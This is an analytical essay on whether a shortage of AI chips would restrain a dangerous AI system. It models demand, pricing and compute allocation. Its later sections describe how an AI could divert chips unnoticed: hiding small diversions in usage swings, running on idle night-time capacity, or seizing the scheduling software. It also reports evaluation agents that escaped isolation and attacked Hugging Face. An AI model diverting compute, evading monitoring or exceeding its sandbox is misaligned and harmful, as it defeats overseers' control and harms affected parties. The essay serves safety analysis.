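| None | 6 months |
| 3x | 1 year |
| 5x | 1.7 years |
| 8x | 5 years |
| 10x | 61 years |
| 10.2x or more | Never ends |

Tenfold growth can't last 61 years, so that figure isn't a realistic forecast. Starting from Exponential View's estimate of around 5 billion tokens per second, five more years of tenfold growth would bring the total to more than 60,000 tokens per second for every person on Earth. But the table does show that continuing growth in demand is the most important unknown in the model. Raising *d* from 5 to 8 adds more than three years, while raising *J* from 10 to 100 with level demand adds only one.

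The tenfold figure is weak evidence about *d*, because token counts combine tokens from small and large models. Suppose a company processes 50 tokens a second with a large model and 50 with a small one that needs a tenth as much computation per token. A year later, it processes 100 with the large model and 900 with the small one. Its token count has grown tenfold, but its computation has grown only 3.5-fold. New hardware alone could almost have supplied that increase.

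The totals also don't account for the growing length of requests, which raises the computation per token, or the reuse of stored results, which lowers it. Part of the growth came from customers buying more tokens because some providers cut their prices over the period, whereas the demand jump and *d* are supposed to measure use at a constant price.

A more basic problem with using these figures to predict a shortage is that they count only tokens that companies actually processed, so there were necessarily enough chips to produce them. If hardware grew 3.4-fold and tokens tenfold, the remaining factor of about 2.9 must have come from better software, smaller models and fuller use of the chips. That is almost the same as the estimate for *e*. The close match between supply and demand in the model may therefore just show that companies processed as many tokens as they could. Without caps or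 outages, customers' use could have grown more than tenfold, but the difference can't be calculated from token counts alone.

The growth rate also changes too quickly for a constant *d* to describe it well. Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate of roughly 30x a year in the first half of 2026, but only about 5x a year in the third quarter. If its need for chips had followed its revenue, the gap would have kept widening until the summer and then started to close. Its need for chips probably grew more slowly than its revenue, but the episode still suggests that slower growth in demand can help end a shortage as much as new chips can.

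In the first months after a capability jump, demand could grow faster than any plausible supply, as it did at the start of 2026. How long this lasts depends on how fast customers find uses for the model and how many uses there are. Past token counts provide little evidence about either if the model can do new kinds of work.

### Prices can clear the queue

A shortage exists only at a given price. If a developer charges enough, the number of people who want to use its model falls to the number it can serve, and the queue disappears that day without any new chips.

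The necessary rise depends on how sensitive customers are to price. Suppose wanted use is proportional to price^(−*s*), where a larger *s* means more sensitive customers. The price that clears the queue is then

New price = Old price × (*J* ÷ *R*)^(1/*s*)

When *J* = 10 and *R* = 3, wanted use is 3.3 times what the developer can serve. The developer then has to multiply its price by 3.3 if *s* is 1, by 1.8 if *s* is 2, and by 11 if *s* is 0.5. These values of *s* are invented, and the true value would probably differ between someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and a bank whose programmers rely on an agent.

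The same number of copies run whether access is rationed by price or by a queue, but a high price favours the customers with the most valuable work, or simply the most money. In May 2026, Epoch AI predicted that scarcity would raise the price of access to the best models and that everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. It didn't expect those users to end up with worse AI than they had before, because small models were improving fast enough to soon match the best models of the time.

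A higher price can also shorten the shortage, because it gives the developer more money to rent chips and gives suppliers a reason to build more. But if a developer uses efficiency gains to cut its prices, people will use its models more, and this growth in *d* will offset part of the gain in *e*.

The end of rationing doesn't show that capacity has caught up with demand. When Anthropic let $20-a-month subscribers use Fable 5 only with paid credits, those who didn't buy credits could no longer use the model, so they stopped running into its usage limits. Complaints about the limits would have fallen even though these subscribers' demand was still unmet.

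Prices in early 2026 may show the same thing across the industry. In Zhu's main index, the price of a given capability fell by more than half between January and December 2025, but didn't fall from January to July 2026. Chip rents rose sharply during the shortage of early 2026, so scarcity may have cancelled out the gains from better software. But Zhu doesn't test that explanation, and his figures for January to July are compatible with anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

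Capacity has caught up when a developer can serve everyone who wants the model, without caps, at its launch price or less. By that standard, capacity had only partly caught up at the launches of November 2026, because prices had fallen but Anthropic's cheapest paid plan still didn't include Fable 5.2.

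## Would the shortage restrain a dangerous AI system?

A shortage of chips restrains a dangerous AI system only if the system needs more chips than it can already use. Taking over the work of 100 million people would require far more copies of the model than one developer can run, while a serious cyberattack might require only a few racks of chips.

An AI system could be dangerous because people misuse it or because it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic puts unintended behaviour first among the 88 risks in its prospectus. The company says its models have behaved in unintended ways and may do so again, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

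### The case for restraint

Suppose a developer finishes a model that is much better than expected, and the model would do serious harm if it could run enough copies of itself. At first, the model has to share the developer's existing chips with customers. If the developer is already rationing access, every extra chip the model uses is one that someone else can't use.

Anthropic's accounts show that in the first half of 2026 it spent about $400 million a month on serving paying customers, who brought in about $2.7 billion a month. An AI system that diverted a tenth of the chips serving those customers would use about $40 million of computing a month and put about $270 million of revenue at risk. Customers would hit their usage limits sooner, and engineers would look for the reason. If half the chips were idle, the same diversion might cost the company nothing and go unnoticed. Large diversions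 are therefore easier to detect during a shortage, which is perhaps the best reason to see the lag as a safeguard.

Outsiders may also be able to check how compute is used. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites research suggesting that governments could detect and count large amounts of compute, and that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable.

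After a one-off tenfold jump in demand, the developer would also have about six months to two years, by the earlier estimates, in which it could test the model, restrict access or warn the government. An AI system trying to get more chips would have to wait for the same factories and power connections as everyone else.

### Research before customers

A developer can use a new model before any customer does. AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, describes how a fictional developer called OpenBrain might do this. Its supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimated that by the end of 2027 OpenBrain could run about a million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6% of its compute.

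In the forecast, the world's AI compute grows tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to the equivalent of 100 million H100s, and OpenBrain's share reaches 15–20%. The company runs its AI researchers on a chip of its own design, which has twice the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed. Better algorithms also shrink its best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion.

| | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
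|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's average compute (H100e) | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Share serving customers | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Share running experiments | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Share running AI researchers | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Copies working as researchers | Not estimated | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second for each copy | Not estimated | 230 | 430 |

The table lists 600,000 copies in late 2027 instead of a million, perhaps because it gives a quarterly average. The remaining compute goes mostly to training and generating training data.

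This is a scenario, not a prediction. Dean calls the division of compute among uses a best guess, and the forecast assumes the very rapid progress in AI 2027. But some of its inputs have held up well. The forecast projected that the world would have the equivalent of 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 16 million were operating. Dean guessed that the leading developer would use 28% of its compute for customers in 2026. According to Anthropic's accounts, the share for paying customers was at most 27% in the first half of that year.

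It is hard to make the number of copies small by changing the technical assumptions. Without the special chip, the same budget would run about half as many. If the model stayed at 10 trillion parameters, scaling the early-2027 figures up to the year-end budget gives about 400,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. With both changes, there would still be about 200,000. A longer context reduces the number more. One of the special chips could hold 440 copies of the largest model if each kept 20,000 tokens available, as Dean assumes, but only about 70 at 128,000.

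The most important assumption is that the copies are superintelligent. If they were only as good as the models of 2026, they might speed up research without transforming it.

OpenBrain's customers might not notice that it prioritizes running AI researchers over serving them. Their share of the compute falls by more than half between 2026 and late 2027, but the fleet grows so fast that they end up with about 1.7 times as many chips. If demand grew faster than that, customers would see rationing, but they couldn't tell whether OpenBrain had too few chips or was using them to run AI researchers.

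Chips still limit research inside the company. Dean keeps the share for AI researchers at 6% because adding more researchers would leave them short of compute for their experiments. A developer whose customers are paying well also gives up revenue when it keeps chips for itself.

People can also decide to hold research back. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). But a shortage doesn't force a developer to do this. Anthropic kept most of its compute for research and internal use while it was rationing customers' access.

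### How many copies are enough?

At the end of 2025, a leading developer's inference fleet could have run roughly 140,000 to 5.7 million copies of a demanding new model, so it may already be large enough for a dangerous system.

However, most of those copies would be answering separate customers. Each would stop when its request ended, and few could communicate with one another. To make them work together, a system would first have to gain control of the fleet or persuade its operators to reassign the chips. The total number of copies therefore indicates how much a system could do with the developer's chips, but not how easily it could get them.

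The next table compares three possible uses of a dangerous system. It assumes that each copy of the system can do about as much work as a person, that one developer uses its entire inference fleet for the task, and that better hardware and software together increase the fleet's capacity 10.2-fold a year.

| Use | Copies needed | Wait with short inputs | Wait with long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack by about 1,200 agents | 1,200 | None | None |
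| AI research with ten times the staff of the leading developers | 100,000 | None | None |
| The work of 100 million people | 100 million | 1.2 years | 2.8 years |

Without any software improvement, the waits in the last row would be 2.3 and 5.4 years. The lag could therefore seriously hinder an AI system that needs to replace workers across the economy, for instance to make people dependent on it or to run factories without them. People could also see the new chips and buildings long before the system had enough copies of itself. The lag limits AI research inside one company much less, and a small group of agents hardly at all.

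Even several hundred agents can cause harm. In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation, some of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the about 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

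Running 1,200 agents doesn't take many chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that one GB200-class chip can run about four copies of Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of input each, so 1,200 copies would fit on about 300 chips, or four racks. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take about 40 of the roughly 4,700 racks that the developer in the estimate above has.

The agents also didn't have to divert any chips. They ran on chips OpenAI had already assigned to the evaluation, so a check for missing computing capacity would not have caught them. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

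A shortage could still stop an attack from growing. If the model needed ten times as much computing power as Kimi K2.6, running 1.2 million agents with long inputs would take about 40,000 racks, which is most of the GB200 and GB300 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. No developer could give that many to an evaluation by mistake. But 1,200 agents can do a lot of damage even if the attack doesn't grow.

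### Better software on the same chips

A system that improved its own efficiency could run more copies without new hardware. In the earlier example of a tenfold demand jump followed by reallocation, the shortage lasts six months if efficiency improves threefold a year. If AI researchers raised that rate to thirtyfold, the shortage would last about three months.

Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint. The same month, Anthropic said Opus 5.5 had cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, Tom's Hardware reports. Part of that saving came from a lower price. If all of it had come from efficiency, the same chips could do about 1.7 times as much work, so the actual increase is smaller. It is also unclear from the amount of code Claude writes how much it contributed to the efficiency gain.

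#### A fixed stock of chips

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or people. In the paper's model, the number of human researchers and the stock of chips for running AI researchers are fixed. AI progress increases both capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is the amount of research that a given number of chips can do on those tasks.

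The tasks depend on one another, so slow progress on some of them holds up the rest. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster but still has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and each task gets fewer of them. Progress also becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. It can keep accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough to make up for this. For efficiency, the test is

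Efficiency returns = Growth rate of efficiency ÷ Growth rate of research effort > 1

Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5x) and total research effort at 0.86 (about 2.4x). The ratio of these rates is 1.07, so each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely enough to keep progress accelerating.

The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45. It comes mainly from the length of tasks that AI succeeds at half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. With each doubling, AI can do about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do.

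These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. The ranges reflect the published evidence, not the odds of each value, so 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion.

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Its growth rate also mattered more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The four estimates behind this input range from about 1.1x to 3.2x a year. The highest, from Gundlach and colleagues, is also the source of the threefold rate used to estimate how long a shortage would last.

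If the model is right, a shortage of new chips might not stop AI research from accelerating. But the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. In the AI 2027 forecast, experiments use almost six times as much compute as the AI researchers themselves by late 2027. If a developer ran short of chips for experiments, more AI researchers might not help much, and an explosion would be less likely than the simulations suggest.

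#### Software waiting for hardware

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the AI that a developer knows how to build from the AI it has enough hardware to run. The model first asks whether improvements in AI research build on each other:

*R* = (Gain in research productivity from better AI × Share of the gain that reaches the next system) ÷ Rate at which progress gets harder

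If *R* is above 1, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If it is below 1, they fade.

A second part of the model adds a hardware limit. Physical headroom is the computing capacity available when the software reaches AGI, divided by the capacity needed to run AGI. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much capacity as AGI and that available capacity grows about 28% a year. In the illustrative scenario, the software takes almost 12 years to go from AGI to superintelligence.

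| Headroom at AGI | Effect on AGI | Effect on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | Delayed by about 4 years |
| 0.75 | Delayed by about 1 year | Delayed by about 8 years |

The lengths of the delays come from the model's formulas and depend heavily on its assumption that hardware grows slowly. At Epoch AI's rate of 3.4-fold a year, capacity would grow 50-fold in just over three years. A headroom of 2 would then cause no delay, because the hardware would be ready long before the software.

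The result is very different if software improves quickly. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software advances from AGI to superintelligence in less than six months. With a headroom of 2 and hardware growing 3.4-fold a year, the shortage of computing capacity would delay superintelligence by almost three years. This supports the capacity-lag argument in the case where people would most want a delay. But all these values are illustrative, including the hundredfold increase in computing needs. If superintelligence needed no more than twice as much capacity as AGI, a headroom of 2 would be enough from the start.

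The hardware limit delays only what the developer can run. It doesn't change *R*, so research continues at the same pace while the developer waits for chips. Burtsev chose this assumption to isolate one effect and notes that computing capacity can also affect research, for example by shortening development cycles. If research continued unhindered, the developer would build up a stock of improvements it couldn't yet use. Renting a large data centre could then suddenly increase what it could run.

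### What the extra months are worth

A delay makes a dangerous system safer only if people use the time well. Gan models a developer that initially uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. This developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the top experts. Gan sets the probability of catastrophe during this period at 75%, a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027.

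In the model, the developer can reduce this probability to 51% by moving chips from customers to safety research. It initially spends more than a third of its compute on safety and reduces the share over time, because early findings help with every later system. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service, and development doesn't slow down. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The absolute numbers are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, but the reduction comes entirely from the extra safety research, so a shortage that leaves the safety share at 5% would not produce it.

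A shortage could even make that research harder to fund, since customers would already lack computing capacity. Gan finds that if capability research uses more than about 64% of the total, some of the extra chips should come from it. Anthropic may be above that level, because at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and some safety work, and the 64% threshold depends heavily on the value assigned to customers' use of AI in Gan's model.

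Anthropic may not want to slow its capability research, however. According to Zvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

Waiting can also leave less time to respond later. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers two countries that agree to pause AI development while their compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but two years later it would need less than six. The numbers are again illustrative, but a developer faces a similar problem during a capacity lag, because its fleet keeps growing while it studies the new model. At 3.4-fold a year, the fleet would grow by about 84% in six months. If the developer discovers a serious problem at the end of that time, the system would have many more chips to use.

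### Who would notice?

The argument that a chip shortage improves safety depends on people controlling how the chips are used. In an emergency, managers could quickly reassign chips from customers to safety tests. But if an AI system controlled the software that assigns work to chips, it could reassign them just as quickly. The total number of chips would still limit the system, but it would no longer have to compete with customers and researchers for them.

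Small diversions are hard to spot even when people are in control. Forty racks would be less than 1% of the example developer's inference fleet, and normal swings in customer use could easily hide a change of that size. The developer would need detailed records of what each rack was doing and an independent person to check them. Zvi notes that Anthropic has agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could help, but only if they can see how the company uses its chips as well as how its models behave in tests.

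Many chips can also sit idle at night and on weekends during a shortage, as Anthropic's peak-hour limits in spring 2026 suggest. If a tenth of its inference chips had been idle outside the 30 hours a week when those limits applied, an AI system could have used about 8% of the fleet's weekly capacity without displacing any customers.

Some dangerous uses of AI look like ordinary business, so the people behind them can pay for computing instead of stealing chips. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint. If that share applied throughout the first nine months, those customers spent about $1.7–2.3 billion. Many were probably other AI developers using Claude's answers to train their own models, which is very different from an attack. But the estimate shows that a company can sell a great deal of computing to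 people who are misusing it, even during a shortage.

The restraint is weakest when developers have more hardware than their customers need. If a dangerous model appeared while Anthropic had spare chips, as it might from 2027 onwards, the model could run on them without slowing service for customers.
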